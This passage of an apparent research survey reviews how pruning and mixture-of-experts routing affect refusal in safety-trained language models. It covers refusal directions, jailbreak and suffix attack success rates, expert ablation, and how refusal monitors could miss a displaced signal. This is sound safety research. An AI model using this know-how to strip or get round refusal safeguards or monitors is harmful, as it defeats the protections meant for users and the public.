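Zhang proposes testing the hypothesis by training the same vision transformer with sparse weights from the start. The two existing results can't settle it because they differ in too many other ways. Gao and colleagues studied Python code and kept as few as one weight in a thousand, while Zhang studied photographs and kept at least one in ten. The test would be more informative with a third model, made by pruning the finished dense model gradually over a long period of training, with deleted weights free to return. All the models would need the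 same final sparsity and similar accuracy, and the comparison would have to count nodes with the LayerNorm limit in place. If the slowly pruned model's circuits shrank as much as those of the model trained sparse from the start, the chance to reorganise would be what shrinks circuits. If neither model's circuits had fewer nodes than the dense model's, the hypothesis would be wrong, at least for image classifiers.

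### When pruning breaks a known circuit

Faumi and Sumanathilaka (2026), in *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models*, examined how pruning affects circuits that other researchers had already mapped. They removed whole attention heads or MLP neurons from GPT-2 small, a language model with 117 million parameters, without retraining it. They removed 30%, 50% or 70% of these parts, choosing them either by the size of their weights or at random.

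The first circuit completes sentences such as "When Anna and Tom arrived, Tom gave a book to" with the name that appears only once. In GPT-2 small, 26 attention heads perform most of this computation. Some detect the repeated name, others suppress it, and "name mover" heads copy the remaining name to the output. The second circuit completes phrases such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a number above 32, and relies mainly on MLP blocks.

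The table shows Faumi and Sumanathilaka's results from selecting parts by weight size. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better.

| Parts removed | Right name | Later year | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.8% | 94.0% | 11.5 |
| 30% of heads | 51.4% | 66.1% | 23.4 |
| 50% of heads | 45.7% | 53.5% | 41.2 |
| 70% of heads | 47.9% | 17.7% | 83.8 |
| 30% of neurons | 17.7% | 0.2% | 74.6 |
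| 50% of neurons | 33.7% | 0.0% | 262.3 |
| 70% of neurons | 42.2% | 0.0% | 18,934 |

Removing half or more of the heads deleted the ones that write the answer, and the model chose between the two names almost at random. Removing 30% of the neurons left all 26 of the circuit's heads in place, but the model chose the wrong name 82% of the time. One name mover gave 65% of its attention to the repeated name and 5% to the right one. Faumi and Sumanathilaka call the first failure zeroing and the second inversion. An auditor who only checked that the circuit's parts were present would miss inversion.

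Perplexity can also fail to reveal the inversion. Removing 30% of the heads at random gave a perplexity of 140.1, nearly twice that of the inverted model, yet the model still chose the right name 36.4% of the time. Testing the behaviour itself does reveal the problem, since the inverted model chose the right name only 17.7% of the time, far below the 50% expected from guessing. A developer would also be unlikely to release the inverted model, because its perplexity is more than six times that of the original.

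The cause of the inversion is uncertain. Faumi and Sumanathilaka argue that pruning removed the largest neurons, which supplied information that the heads need, but they describe their method as removing the smallest. A simpler explanation is that the model defaults to the name that has appeared twice, because the heads that suppress the repeated name kept only 21% of their direct contribution.

In the year task, removing neurons destroyed the computation, while removing heads weakened it more gradually. Which parts a model can do without therefore depends on the circuit. Refusal seems to need both heads and neurons, since many refusals in Zong and colleagues' transplant experiment required trained attention and MLP weights together.

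### Applying this to safety circuits

All of this evidence concerns image classes, names and years, not safety behaviour. Faumi and Sumanathilaka suggest that pruning might reverse a safety mechanism instead of weakening it, but they describe their remarks on refusal as extrapolation, because GPT-2 small has had no safety training. They also warn that larger models have more redundancy and that retraining might repair the failures they saw. If inversion is a return to a default, the analogy with refusal has some force, since a chat model that loses its refusals would probably comply rather than behave at random.

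Zhang's results suggest that finding 70% fewer weights in a pruned chat model's refusal circuit would not, by itself, be evidence of concentration. It is harder to predict from them whether the number of nodes would rise, fall or stay the same, because chat models learn refusals differently from how the classifier learns image classes. The classifier learns all the classes together and has a separate output for each, whereas safety training adds most of a chat model's refusals late, and they pass through something close to a single direction.

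Pruning may also affect the stages of refusal unequally. In Zhang's models, classes with larger circuits tended to lose more accuracy at 90% sparsity, with a rank correlation of about 0.4. If refusal followed this pattern, pruning would damage the recognition of harm, which probably involves many parts, more than the narrow decision to refuse. A pruned model might then keep its refusal direction but fail to activate it for requests that are less obviously harmful. Circuit size is unlikely to be the only influence, since *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) reports that rarely active features survive pruning in language models better than common ones.

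The restoration test would suit refusal well. Researchers could find the refusal circuit in a chat model, prune the model, and check whether restoring the circuit's weights brings back more refusals than restoring the same number of weights elsewhere. They would have to test harmless requests too. To find out whether the circuit had shrunk, they would also need an unpruned copy of the model with the same extra training, because further training alone can change how often a model refuses.

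## What happens to refusal when a safety-trained model is pruned?

Chat models usually refuse fewer harmful requests after pruning removes half of their weights. The drop ranges from almost nothing to more than 40 percentage points, and the refusal rate alone isn't enough to identify what went wrong. The refusal signal may have moved to another direction or layer, where a monitor built for the original model would miss it even if the model still refuses. The refusal mechanism may have weakened, so that the model understands harmful requests but fulfils more of them. Or pruning may have damaged the whole model so badly that it neither refuses nor helps.

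### The refusal direction survives

Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*, looked for the refusal direction in compressed versions of Llama-2-7B-chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They set half the weights to zero, using Wanda or magnitude pruning, without retraining. For comparison, they also quantized the original models, which keeps every weight but reduces its precision from 16 bits to 8.

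Chhabra and Khalili applied Arditi and colleagues' method at every layer, and at several tokens near the end of the prompt, to get many candidate directions. From those that could induce refusals when added and barely changed the model's response to harmless requests when removed, they chose the one whose removal suppressed refusal most on 32 harmful requests. In every compressed model, removing the chosen direction made harmful requests succeed much more often, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones. Refusal therefore still depends on a single direction after 50% pruning, even in models that have become less safe. Chhabra and Khalili did not count the blocks that contribute to this direction, so their result doesn't show whether pruning concentrated or scattered the rest of the mechanism.

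Pruning often changed the best token position and layer for finding the refusal direction, but quantization never did. In Llama-2, the best position moved from the last token of the prompt to the fifth from last under all three kinds of pruning, and the best layer moved from 14 to 12 under two of them. In Llama-3, the best layer moved from 12 to 13 in one of two pruned versions. The paper gives Llama-3's original token inconsistently, so it is unclear whether the token changed too.

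A change in the selected token or layer is limited evidence that pruning reorganised the refusal mechanism. The search reports only the winning candidate, and with 32 test requests, a slight change in the model could alter which of two nearly equal candidates wins. Pruning also seems to change the direction itself. Its cosine similarity to the original, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, fell to between 0.34 and 0.54 in Llama-2, whereas quantized models stayed at 0.99 or above. But most of these comparisons are between different tokens or layers, where directions may differ even in an unpruned model. The clearest comparison is the Llama-3 version where the selected token and layer stayed the same, with a similarity of 0.90, or an angle of about 26 degrees.

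### How much safety the pruned models lost

Wanda needs sample text, called calibration data, to measure how active each weight's input is. Chhabra and Khalili used either ordinary instructions or harmful requests paired with refusals for this. They tested each model on 100 harmful requests with a phrase test like Wei and colleagues'.

The plain requests in the table lack the markers that normally surround a user's message, which is probably why even the original Llama-2 answers some of them. The sampling attack varies how the model picks its words and draws five responses to each request. The suffix attack adds a string of characters optimised to prevent refusal.

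| Model | Similarity to original direction | Plain request | Sampling attack, no chat markers | Sampling attack, chat markers | Suffix attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, unpruned | 1 | 16% | 27% | 0.6% | 9% |
| Wanda, refusal data | 0.35 | 17% | 26% | 0% | 13% |
| Wanda, ordinary data | 0.54 | 17% | 31.6% | 2.2% | 24% |
| Magnitude pruning | 0.34 | 60% | 49.6% | 1% | 35% |
| Llama-3, unpruned | 1 | 1% | 4.6% | 5.4% | 1% |
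| Wanda, refusal data | 0.73 | 1% | 7.6% | 7% | 4% |
| Wanda, ordinary data | 0.90 | 4% | 12% | 11.2% | 13% |

Pruning Llama-2 with Wanda barely affected its response to plain requests, while magnitude pruning nearly quadrupled the attack success rate. Some of that gap reflects general damage, since the magnitude-pruned model averaged about 54% on five ordinary language tasks, compared with about 60% and 61% for the two Wanda versions. Llama-3 lost so much ability under magnitude pruning that Chhabra and Khalili left it out.

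With the usual chat markers in place, 99% of the magnitude-pruned Llama-2's responses to the sampling attack still contained a refusal phrase. The model seems to have kept the ability to refuse but to need the familiar format to trigger it, which suggests that pruning weakened the refusal mechanism without destroying it. A developer who tested only correctly formatted requests would have seen almost no change.

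Calibrating on refusals preserved more safety than calibrating on ordinary instructions and lowered average accuracy by less than two points. The difference was clearest under the suffix attack, which succeeded 13% of the time with refusal calibration and 24% with ordinary calibration in Llama-2, and 4% and 13% in Llama-3. Weights that matter for refusing may be barely active on ordinary text, in which case Wanda deletes them unless the calibration sample includes requests that the model should refuse. However, the calibration requests came from the same collection as the test requests, so the advantage might shrink on unfamiliar kinds of harm.

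Chhabra and Khalili's figures cast doubt on their argument that pruned models lose more safety than quantized ones because of the altered direction. In both Llama models, calibration on refusals changed the direction more than calibration on ordinary instructions did, but it preserved more safety. Storing weights in 8 bits also changes a model much less than deleting half of them, so quantization could preserve both the direction and the refusals without one causing the other.

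They also tried to repair the pruned models by amplifying what one layer writes along the original direction r:

W′ = W + α r rᵀ W

Here W is a matrix that writes to the residual stream, and α sets the size of the boost. The repair reduced the success of most attacks. In Llama-2 pruned on ordinary data, the suffix attack's success rate fell from 24% to about 14%. After magnitude pruning, the rate for plain requests fell from 60% to 48%. The original direction therefore still influences refusal, even in models where another direction scores best. This fits a weakened signal better than one that has moved completely to another direction. But Chhabra and Khalili did not report applying the same boost to an unpruned model, or how often the repaired models refused harmless requests, so the boost may simply make any model more likely to refuse.

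### When the whole model breaks

Elluru, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistically Interpreting Compression in Vision-Language Models*, separated harmful answers from nonsense, which a phrase test can't do. They studied LLaVA-v1.6-13B, which answers questions about images. They built 420 pairs of harmful and harmless inputs, with the harm in the text, the picture, or words written inside the picture. A second language model judged whether each response to a harmful input was a refusal and whether it made sense.

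The last column of the table, calculated from their results, gives the share of refusals among the answers that made sense.

| Compression | Genuine refusal | Incoherent answer | Harmful compliance | Refusals among coherent answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.0% | 0.0% | 61.0% | 39% |
| Wanda, 10% | 37.0% | 1.4% | 61.6% | 38% |
| Wanda, 20% | 35.6% | 2.1% | 62.3% | 36% |
| Wanda, 30% | 31.7% | 3.8% | 64.4% | 33% |
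| Wanda, 50% | 22.0% | 22.0% | 56.1% | 28% |
| 4-bit quantization | 33.9% | 1.9% | 64.2% | 35% |

At 50% sparsity, genuine refusals fell by 17 percentage points, but harmful answers became rarer too, because the model produced nonsense 22% of the time. If the coherent answers had included refusals at the original rate of 39%, about 30% of all answers would have been refusals. By this rough estimate, half of the 17-point loss comes from incoherence and half from a weaker tendency to refuse. (This assumes that the requests that now get nonsense were no more or less likely than others to be refused before.)

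Up to 30% sparsity, the model refuses less and gives harmful answers more often, while incoherent answers stay below 4%. Nearly all the loss therefore comes from weakened refusal rather than incoherence. Severe quantization can also do harm, and quantizing to 4 bits did about as much as pruning 20–30% of the weights.

In *What Breaks and What Comes Back*, Dhoka, Pandhare and colleagues (2026) found larger drops in refusal alongside much worse general damage. They deleted whole layers from four chat models with 1.2 to 1.7 billion parameters, choosing the layers that changed their input least. The remaining layers are still dense, so this pruning does not produce a weight-sparse model. Removing 12.5–25% of the layers cut refusal of unsafe requests from 66–97% to 29–51%. But the models also kept at most 7% of their original accuracy on school mathematics and at most 5% of their original ability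 to call software functions.

Refusal was one of the abilities that best survived pruning. Dhoka and colleagues averaged the rate of refusing unsafe requests with the rate of answering harmless ones, so a model that ignored the difference would score 50%. After correction for chance, the pruned models kept between 29% and 64% of their original score. They could still partly tell unsafe requests from harmless ones when they could do almost no mathematics, which is evidence against the idea that pruning always removes refusal first.

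Brief retraining brought back much of what the models had lost, but its effect on refusal depended on the training data. The original Qwen model refused 97% of unsafe requests and 51% of harmless ones. The pruned version was similarly overcautious when retrained on a mixture that included the original's refusals, refusing 59% of harmless requests. When retrained instead on a mixture with no safety data, it refused 50% of unsafe requests and 6% of harmless ones. The refusal rate after retraining may therefore reflect the new data more than the pruning.

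### Localization scores and what pruning damages

If a few parts of a model are responsible for refusal, pruning them should weaken refusal more than pruning other parts. To test this, Elluru and colleagues ranked 81 parts of LLaVA: the attention and MLP blocks in each of its 40 language-model layers, plus the projector, which converts image features into the language model's input. They scored each part by activation patching. They replaced the part's activation on a harmful input with its activation on the matching harmless one, then measured the change in the model's preference for words that begin a refusal.

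Pruning half the weights in the 30 highest-scoring parts reduced genuine refusals to 32.5%. Pruning 30 parts chosen at random reduced them to 32.6% on average over ten trials, so the ranking made no detectable difference. The projector had the highest score, but pruning it alone left the refusal rate at 35.8%, the smallest drop among these tests.

When the harm is in the picture, all the evidence of it must pass through the projector, even if the projector does nothing specific to safety. Replacing the projector's output with its output for a harmless picture effectively changes the request. A part can therefore get a high patching score because it carries the relevant information, but the score doesn't show that damaging the part would disable refusal.

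The 30 parts may still be necessary. Wanda keeps the half of each part's weights that contributes most to its output, so an essential part can still function after pruning. The control is also fairly weak, because 30 parts drawn at random from 81 would include about 11 of the top 30. A sharper test would completely disable a much smaller set and compare the effect with that of disabling random sets that exclude the top-ranked parts.

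The choice of model also limits the finding. LLaVA complied with 61% of the harmful inputs before any pruning, so the experiment studied a refusal mechanism that failed more often than it worked. Elluru and colleagues conclude that refusal is neither fully localized nor fully diffuse. That is reasonable for LLaVA, but specific parts might matter more in a better-trained model that refuses reliably.

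Li, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Safety Realignment*, report a result that seems to favour localization. They pruned half the weights of six vision-language models with Wanda, which raised the average rate of unsafe responses by 2.7 to 15.5 percentage points. They then identified the attention heads whose removal most changed each model's internal response to harmful requests. In those heads, they restored the pruned weights that scored high for refusing and at least moderately for ordinary answers.

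Restoring fewer than two in every 10,000 deleted weights recovered 15–37% of the lost safety in five of the models, and all of it in LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral. That model had lost only 2.9 points, and its full recovery depended on the search settings. Under the least favourable settings reported, it recovered about 36%. In two text-only models, restoring between one and two deleted weights per million reduced unsafe responses per hundred requests from 6 to 4 (Qwen2.5-7B) and from 23 to 19 (Llama-3.1-8B).

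These effects are large for so few weights, but the study didn't test whether restoring the same number of weights elsewhere would have a similar effect. Zhang's restoration experiment was persuasive because it included that control. This study compares its method only with restoring whole heads, which brought back 18 to 650 times as many weights but recovered less safety. That suggests some weights in those heads reduce refusal.

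The two studies can both be right, because a handful of weights inside a block may matter even if the block as a whole is no more vulnerable than its neighbours. Damage also changes which parts matter. Siu and colleagues found that almost no single component was critical until they had removed the alternatives. Pruning may likewise delete a model's backup routes, so that restoring one route makes a visible difference.

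Li and colleagues also found that the models most sensitive to losing single attention heads tended to lose the most safety under pruning, with a rank correlation of 0.89. This would fit the worry that concentrated mechanisms are fragile. But it is at most weak evidence, because the study covered only six models and the top two in both rankings came from the same family.

### Protecting chosen parts

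*Alignment-Constrained Dynamic Pruning for LLMs* (Patel, Gervacio and colleagues, 2025) describes a method meant to keep the parts relevant to refusal from being pruned, rather than repair the model afterwards. The method chooses which channels to switch off separately for each batch of prompts. It first runs a small sample of the input a few layers ahead and compares the resulting channel activity with stored patterns from harmful and harmless prompts. If the activity is clearly closer to the harmful pattern, the method keeps the channels that were most active on harmful prompts, then selects the other channels to keep by the usual importance score.

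With 30% of the prunable channels switched off, the highest reported refusal rate on jailbreak prompts was 57% with the protection, compared with 38% for the same kind of pruning without it and 32% for random pruning. The paper reports two different sets of gains for Llama-2-7B-chat, so it is unclear which of its three models these figures describe, but the protected versions did better in all three.

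This shows that the choice of which parts to keep affects how much refusal survives, but not that refusal is concentrated. The method reserves up to 30% of all channels for safety, which is more than 40% of those it keeps. Channels that are active on harmful prompts may represent the topic instead of producing the refusal. Patel and colleagues assume that these channels include the refusal circuitry, but do not test this by disabling them separately. The method also has to detect a harmful prompt first, so its success depends partly on a detector that an attacker could try to fool.

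### When pruning increased refusal

Early work suggested the opposite. In *Pruning for Protection*, Hasan, Rugina and Wang (2024) used Wanda to prune 10%, 20% or 30% of the weights in the attention layers of three 7-billion-parameter chat models. They inserted 225 harmful tasks into ten jailbreak prompts, such as instructions to play a character with no restrictions.

Llama-2-chat, the most thoroughly safety-trained of the three, refused more of these prompts as sparsity rose to 20%, with an average gain of 8.5% across five kinds of harm. At 30% sparsity, it became less safe than the unpruned model. Vicuna improved moderately, and Mistral, which refused least to begin with, hardly changed. Pruning only the attention layers helped Llama-2 more than pruning the MLP layers or all layers.

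Incoherent output can't explain the gain in safety, because a model that produced nonsense would have looked less safe. The judge sorted responses into refusals, incomplete answers and correct answers, and Hasan and colleagues counted incomplete answers as successful attacks. Llama-2's general abilities also declined little at 20% sparsity. It scored 47.5 on a broad knowledge test, compared with 48.3 before pruning.

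Hasan and colleagues suggest that pruning reduced the model's attention to the jailbreak text surrounding the harmful task. They measured the share of attention from words in the task that went to other words in the task rather than to the surrounding story. That share peaked at 20% sparsity, as did the refusal rate. This is only a correlation, but it offers a plausible explanation for how refusals could increase without a change in the refusal mechanism.

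It may also explain why Elluru and colleagues saw refusals fall slightly at 10% and 20% sparsity. Most of their inputs were direct requests, with no long story for the model to ignore, and their model had weaker safety training than Llama-2-chat. The difference in the amount pruned is also larger than it looks from the percentages. Attention layers contain about a third of the weights in Llama-2's layers, so pruning 20% of the attention weights removes only about 7% of the total.

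Other results in the paper are less convincing. Pruning 30% of the weights reduced an automated attack's successes from 4 out of 10 to none, a drop that Hasan and colleagues call statistically significant. But they tried four levels of sparsity, and at 40% the attack again succeeded 4 times. On a larger set of 5,720 jailbreak prompts, the original Llama-2 already refused 5,699 and the best pruned version refused 5,706, so there was almost no room to improve.

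### Why the studies disagree

No pruning method is safest everywhere. Wanda did far less harm than magnitude pruning in Llama-2, but it was the worst of the three methods that Li and colleagues tried on Qwen2.5-VL, where it raised the rate of unsafe responses from 1.9% to 14.5%. SparseGPT, which adjusts the remaining weights to compensate for the deleted ones, raised it only to 3.1%, though it reduced general ability slightly more. *UniComp* (2026), a comparison of compression methods, found that compressed models can keep their performance without keeping their safety. When Orgad and colleagues pruned weights behind harmful answers, however, refusals increased in safety-trained models but decreased in models without such training.

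Pruning more weights generally makes a model less safe, but beyond some point the loss of general ability becomes the larger effect. Li and colleagues found that Qwen2-VL gave unsafe responses 6.8% of the time before pruning, 10.7% at 40% sparsity, 22.2% at 50% and 27.1% at 60%. Its average score on ordinary tasks fell from 85.9 to 82.8, 76.1 and 48.2 at the same levels. At 40% sparsity the damage is mostly to safety, but by 60% the model has also lost much of its usefulness.

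The placement of the zeros matters as well as their number. Some chips run faster if exactly two of every four neighbouring weights are zero, a pattern called 2:4. *Benchmarking Trustworthiness of SLMs* (2026) reports that 2:4 reduces trustworthiness more than the looser 4:8 pattern, and that both reduce it more than unrestricted placement. In Qwen2-VL, however, switching from unrestricted placement to 2:4 at the same sparsity lowered the score on ordinary tasks by almost 19 points and raised unsafe responses by only 1.2.

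Calibration data probably matter more for some pruning methods than for others. *Rethinking Calibration for High-Sparsity LLM Pruning* (2026) found that, at 60% sparsity, the choice of data changed a Llama model's general performance by 18.8 points under SparseGPT and 4.4 points under Wanda. SparseGPT uses the data both to choose which weights to keep and to adjust them. The study did not measure safety, but it suggests that the gap between calibrating on refusal data and on ordinary data could be larger under SparseGPT than the one Chhabra and Khalili found under Wanda.

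The way researchers score refusals may account for as much disagreement as any of these factors. Chhabra and Khalili pruned half the weights of an 8-billion-parameter Llama-3 model with Wanda, as did Li and colleagues. Both teams calibrated the pruning on ordinary instructions from the same collection and tested the model on the first 100 requests of the same benchmark. Successful attacks rose from 1 to 4 in the first study, while unsafe responses rose from 4 to 23 in the second. The teams used different releases of the model (3 and 3.1), but they also scored responses differently, since Li and colleagues used a safety classifier instead of a list of phrases.

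A test that looks for refusal phrases can count a harmful answer as a refusal. When Li and colleagues asked a pruned model how to set up a fake investment scheme, its output included a statement that fraud is illegal and unethical, followed by instructions. Chhabra and Khalili's test would have counted this answer as a refusal because "unethical" is on their list of refusal phrases. Phrase tests can also miss refusals. Dhoka and colleagues found that theirs had missed refusals containing a curly apostrophe, which one of their models used. After they fixed it, the test agreed with a human reader on 92% of responses.

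At 50% sparsity, LLaVA refuses less and often produces nonsense, but neither a refusal-phrase test nor a count of harmful answers would show both changes. A phrase test that made no mistakes would make the pruned model look much less safe than the original, because the share of harmful requests it doesn't refuse rises from 61% to 78%. Counting only harmful answers would make it look safer, because the share of requests that get one falls from 61% to 56%.

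Researchers would need several measurements on the same pruned model to tell whether its refusal mechanism has moved, weakened or broken. They could compare the refusal direction at the original layer and token as well as at the new best position, and check whether a monitor trained on the original model still works. They would also have to test harmless requests and grade answers for coherence and usable harmful content. Comparing the pruned model with an unpruned one of equally poor general ability, perhaps made by adding random noise to the weights, would show whether pruning impairs refusal more than other kinds of damage do.

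## Do mixture-of-experts models gather refusal into a few experts?

The pruned models described so far were built as dense networks, and the models trained with sparse weights are small and have no safety training. Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their weights for each token, though the weights themselves are not sparse. Mistral AI's Mixtral, for example, has 46.7 billion weights and uses 12.9 billion for any one token. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, call such designs ubiquitous in large language models. Many of these models have had safety training, and they are already divided into experts that researchers can count and switch off. Studying them can show whether the sparse design that developers use at scale concentrates refusal in a few experts, though not what weight-sparse training would do to refusal.

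### How a token reaches its experts

A mixture-of-experts layer replaces the usual MLP block with several separate MLPs, called experts, and a router that chooses among them. Every token still passes through the same attention block.

When a token's vector x arrives, the router multiplies it by a matrix R to get one score per expert, s = Rx. It turns the scores into weights that sum to 1:

pₑ = exp(sₑ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

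The layer then runs only the k experts with the highest weights and adds up their outputs:

y = Σ pₑ · expertₑ(x), over the top k experts

Suppose a layer has four experts with scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1. Their weights are 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03. If k is 2, the layer runs the first two experts and adds 0.64 times the first output to 0.24 times the second. (Mixtral rescales the chosen weights to sum to 1, which here gives 0.73 and 0.27.) The result goes into the residual stream, and the next layer repeats the process with its own router and experts.

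Without a correction, a router tends to send nearly all its input to a few experts, so developers usually add a training penalty for uneven use. Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) point out in *RouterInterp* that this penalty makes it harder for an expert to specialise in one subject. The router has to spread each batch of training text over all the experts, even if the batch covers only a few subjects.

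### Entropy as a measure of concentration

To see whether harmful prompts use different experts, researchers take the share of tokens that each expert receives on harmful prompts and subtract its share on harmless ones. Entropy summarises whether a few experts account for most of these differences. One way to calculate it is to divide the size of each difference, ignoring its sign, by the total of all the sizes. This gives fractions q that sum to 1, and the entropy is

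H = −Σ q ln q

In a layer with eight experts, if one expert gains 20 percentage points on harmful prompts, another loses 20 and the rest don't change, there are two fractions of ½ and H is ln 2, or 0.69. If four experts gain 5 points each and the other four lose 5 each, there are eight fractions of ⅛ and H is ln 8, or 2.08. Raising e to the power H gives two and eight, the number of experts that changed in each case.

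Entropy does not measure how large the differences are. It would also be 0.69 if one expert gained a single point and another lost one, so a low value can result from a trivial change in routing.

### Routing on harmful prompts

In *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models*, Marbut, Wheeler and Olson (2026) recorded how three chat models routed 200 harmful and 200 harmless prompts. The models were OLMoE from the Allen Institute for AI, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, and Mixtral. For the last five tokens of each prompt, they counted how often each expert ranked first in its layer. In OLMoE and gpt-oss-20b, most experts ranked first about equally often on both kinds of prompt, but a few did so much more often on one kind than the other. In Mixtral, the differences were spread more widely across the experts.

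The entropies in the table are averages over three settings, one without a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the user's message) and two with safety instructions. The paper doesn't give its entropy formula, so the values can be used to compare models but can't be converted into a number of experts.

| | OLMoE | gpt-oss-20b | Mixtral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers | 16 | 24 | 32 |
| Experts per layer | 64 | 32 | 8 |
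| Experts used per token | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| Weights per expert | 6.3 million | 24.9 million | 176 million |
| Entropy, first-ranked expert only | 2.05 | 1.48 | 3.23 |
| Entropy, all selected experts | 2.95 | 2.04 | 3.19 |

Counting only the first-ranked expert exaggerates the concentration. In gpt-oss-20b, the first expert has on average only 1.1 times the weight of the fourth, so the count leaves out three experts with nearly the same weight. When Marbut and colleagues included every selected expert, entropy rose by 38% in gpt-oss-20b and 44% in OLMoE but hardly changed in Mixtral.

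Mixtral's experts may have to be versatile because there are so few of them. An average Mixtral expert processes a quarter of all tokens, so it is unlikely that any expert deals only with harmful requests. Each is also 28 times as large as an OLMoE expert, so a compact refusal mechanism could share an expert with many other functions without showing up in the routing.

*Safety-Oriented Routing Analysis of Mixtral MoE Under Benign and Harmful Prompts* (Siddiky, 2026) also found little separation. Siddiky calculated the entropy of the routing itself, not of the differences. On average, a layer effectively used 6.7 of its eight experts for harmless prompts and 6.9 for harmful ones. For 216 of the model's 256 experts, the share of routing differed by less than five percentage points between the two groups. Of the other 40, 22 had a larger share for harmless prompts and 18 for harmful ones. With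 only ten prompts in each group, these larger differences may reflect the prompts' subjects as much as their harmfulness.

Siddiky's second score measured how sensitive the model's text predictions were to each expert's routing weights. By that score, eight of the ten most important experts were the same for both groups.

### Does routing follow the refusal or the topic?

Many harmful prompts share topics, such as weapons, drugs or fraud, as well as being harmful. As Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick explain, a router is a linear map, so tokens with similar vectors get similar scores. Prompts about explosives would therefore tend to share experts even if none of those experts contributed to refusal. The router may also respond to a refusal signal that earlier layers have written into the residual stream, in which case the change in routing is a consequence of the decision to refuse.

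In *RARE*, Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) tried to separate topic from behaviour. They gave models the same harmful request followed by either a refusal or a compliant answer, and compared the eight most heavily used experts in each layer. In gpt-oss-20b, the refusal and the compliant answer shared an average of 7.92 of the eight, while refusals of two different requests shared only 5.34. The figures were 7.84 and 5.79 for a DeepSeek model, and 7.18 and 6.71 for a Qwen model.

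They also rewrote harmful requests as harmless ones with similar wording, for example changing a request about stealing an identity into one about getting a legal identity. Routing differed less than half as much between a request and its rewrite as between two random harmful prompts or two random harmless ones (0.10 compared with 0.23–0.24 on a standard measure of divergence).

So routing depends more on what a prompt is about than on whether the model refuses it. This is only an observation, though, and the averages don't rule out a few refusal experts. In gpt-oss-20b, an overlap of 7.92 in each of 24 layers means that about two of the 192 top places went to different experts. In the Qwen model, about 39 of 384 did. An expert could also be essential to refusal without any change in routing if it is active in both cases but produces a different output.

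Two studies of expert specialisation give another reason for caution, because neither suggests that an expert often used on harmful prompts is likely to be a specialist in harm. Lasy and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, which re-express a model's activations as a few active features out of many, to find the 20 features that best predict when the router picks each expert. In the layers they examined in OLMoE and gpt-oss-20b, an expert's 20 features fell into about 11 different groups of meaning. An expert specialising in one subject would have one group, and random assignment would give about 17. Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) give a different account in *The Expert Strikes Back*, describing experts in OLMoE's deeper layers as performing narrow operations, such as closing a LaTeX bracket.

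### Switching experts off

*SAFEx* (Lai, Liao and colleagues, 2025) provides the main causal evidence for concentration. It used routing statistics to select between 2 and 12 experts in each of four chat models, including Mixtral, and disabled them. Refusals of harmful requests fell by 20–22 percentage points. That is a large effect for less than 1% of the experts, but most of the refusals remained, so these experts are not a bottleneck of the kind found in dense models.

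Lai and colleagues did not report disabling the same number of random experts, but they did try choosing experts without their check for stability across samples of prompts. In a Qwen model, disabling the 15 experts chosen this way lowered refusals by 7 points, compared with 22 points for the 12 chosen with the check. The effect therefore seems to depend on which experts are disabled, not just on how many.

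Siddiky's test on Mixtral is weaker. Disabling five experts that favoured harmless prompts reduced refusals from 24 to 14 out of 100 harmful requests. Disabling five chosen by the sensitivity score reduced them from 34 to 22. The two starting figures, 24 and 34, come from the same intact model and differ by as much as the first effect. In the first test, 18 requests went from refused to answered and 8 went the other way, an imbalance that chance alone would produce about 8% of the time. The second test's split of 15 to 3 is much harder to attribute to chance, but the test did not disable random experts for comparison, so the drop could reflect general damage to the model. All ten experts favoured harmless prompts, so if they do contribute to refusal, a search for the experts most active on harmful prompts would miss them.

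An expert's use is a poor guide to its importance on ordinary text too. Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, removed single experts from three models and checked whether any of four routing and activity statistics predicted the resulting damage at the same token. They found no reliable relationship in any of 60 combinations of statistic, layer and model. Experts were also redundant at the layers tested among the first ten of OLMoE's 16, where removing seven of the eight active experts barely worsened the model's predictions on average. If refusal is similarly redundant, that would help explain why so much of it survives when a dozen experts are removed.

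### Separating the experts from the rest of the layer

Marbut and colleagues also ran a causal test that changed activations instead of disabling experts. They calculated a refusal direction for each expert from its average outputs on harmful and harmless prompts, and subtracted it while the model ran. They compared this with subtracting the direction found in the whole layer's output, which includes attention and everything earlier layers added to the residual stream. The table shows the share of harmful requests that received a substantive answer, combined over the three system-prompt settings.

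| Direction subtracted | OLMoE | gpt-oss-20b | Mixtral |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 0% | 20% |
| Whole layer | 92% | 81% | 82% |
| One expert, same layer | 90% | 38% | 18% |
| All selected experts, same layer | 71% | 57% | 32% |
| One expert, any layer | 85% | 58% | 60% |

According to the paper, steering one expert recovers an average of 78% of the whole-layer effect if the search can choose any layer, and 54% if it must use the same layer. These percentages are too high because they include answers that the models give without any steering. By the paper's calculation, OLMoE would recover more than half of the effect with no steering at all. Subtracting the unsteered answers lowers the averages to about 73% and 45%. In Mixtral, one expert in the same layer recovers nothing.

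Counting only substantive answers also understates the effect on refusal. In gpt-oss-20b, subtracting one expert's direction in the same layer cut refusals from 100% to 3%, but 59% of the responses were neither refusals nor substantive answers. Subtracting a single expert's direction can evidently disrupt refusal while also keeping the model from working normally.

Even these results don't show that the chosen expert produces refusals. Its input already contains any refusal signal from earlier layers, so its output may just pass that signal on. To calculate the directions, Marbut and colleagues had to force every token through every expert, including tokens the router would have sent elsewhere. Experts with large routing differences gave better directions than randomly chosen ones only in gpt-oss-20b. In OLMoE, experts with large routing differences had no significant advantage, although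 a few experts also stood out in the first-place counts.

In every model, steering all the selected experts in the layer was less effective than steering the whole layer, so some of the refusal signal bypasses that layer's experts. That part may come from attention or from experts in earlier layers, so the difference in effectiveness does not measure how much attention contributes.

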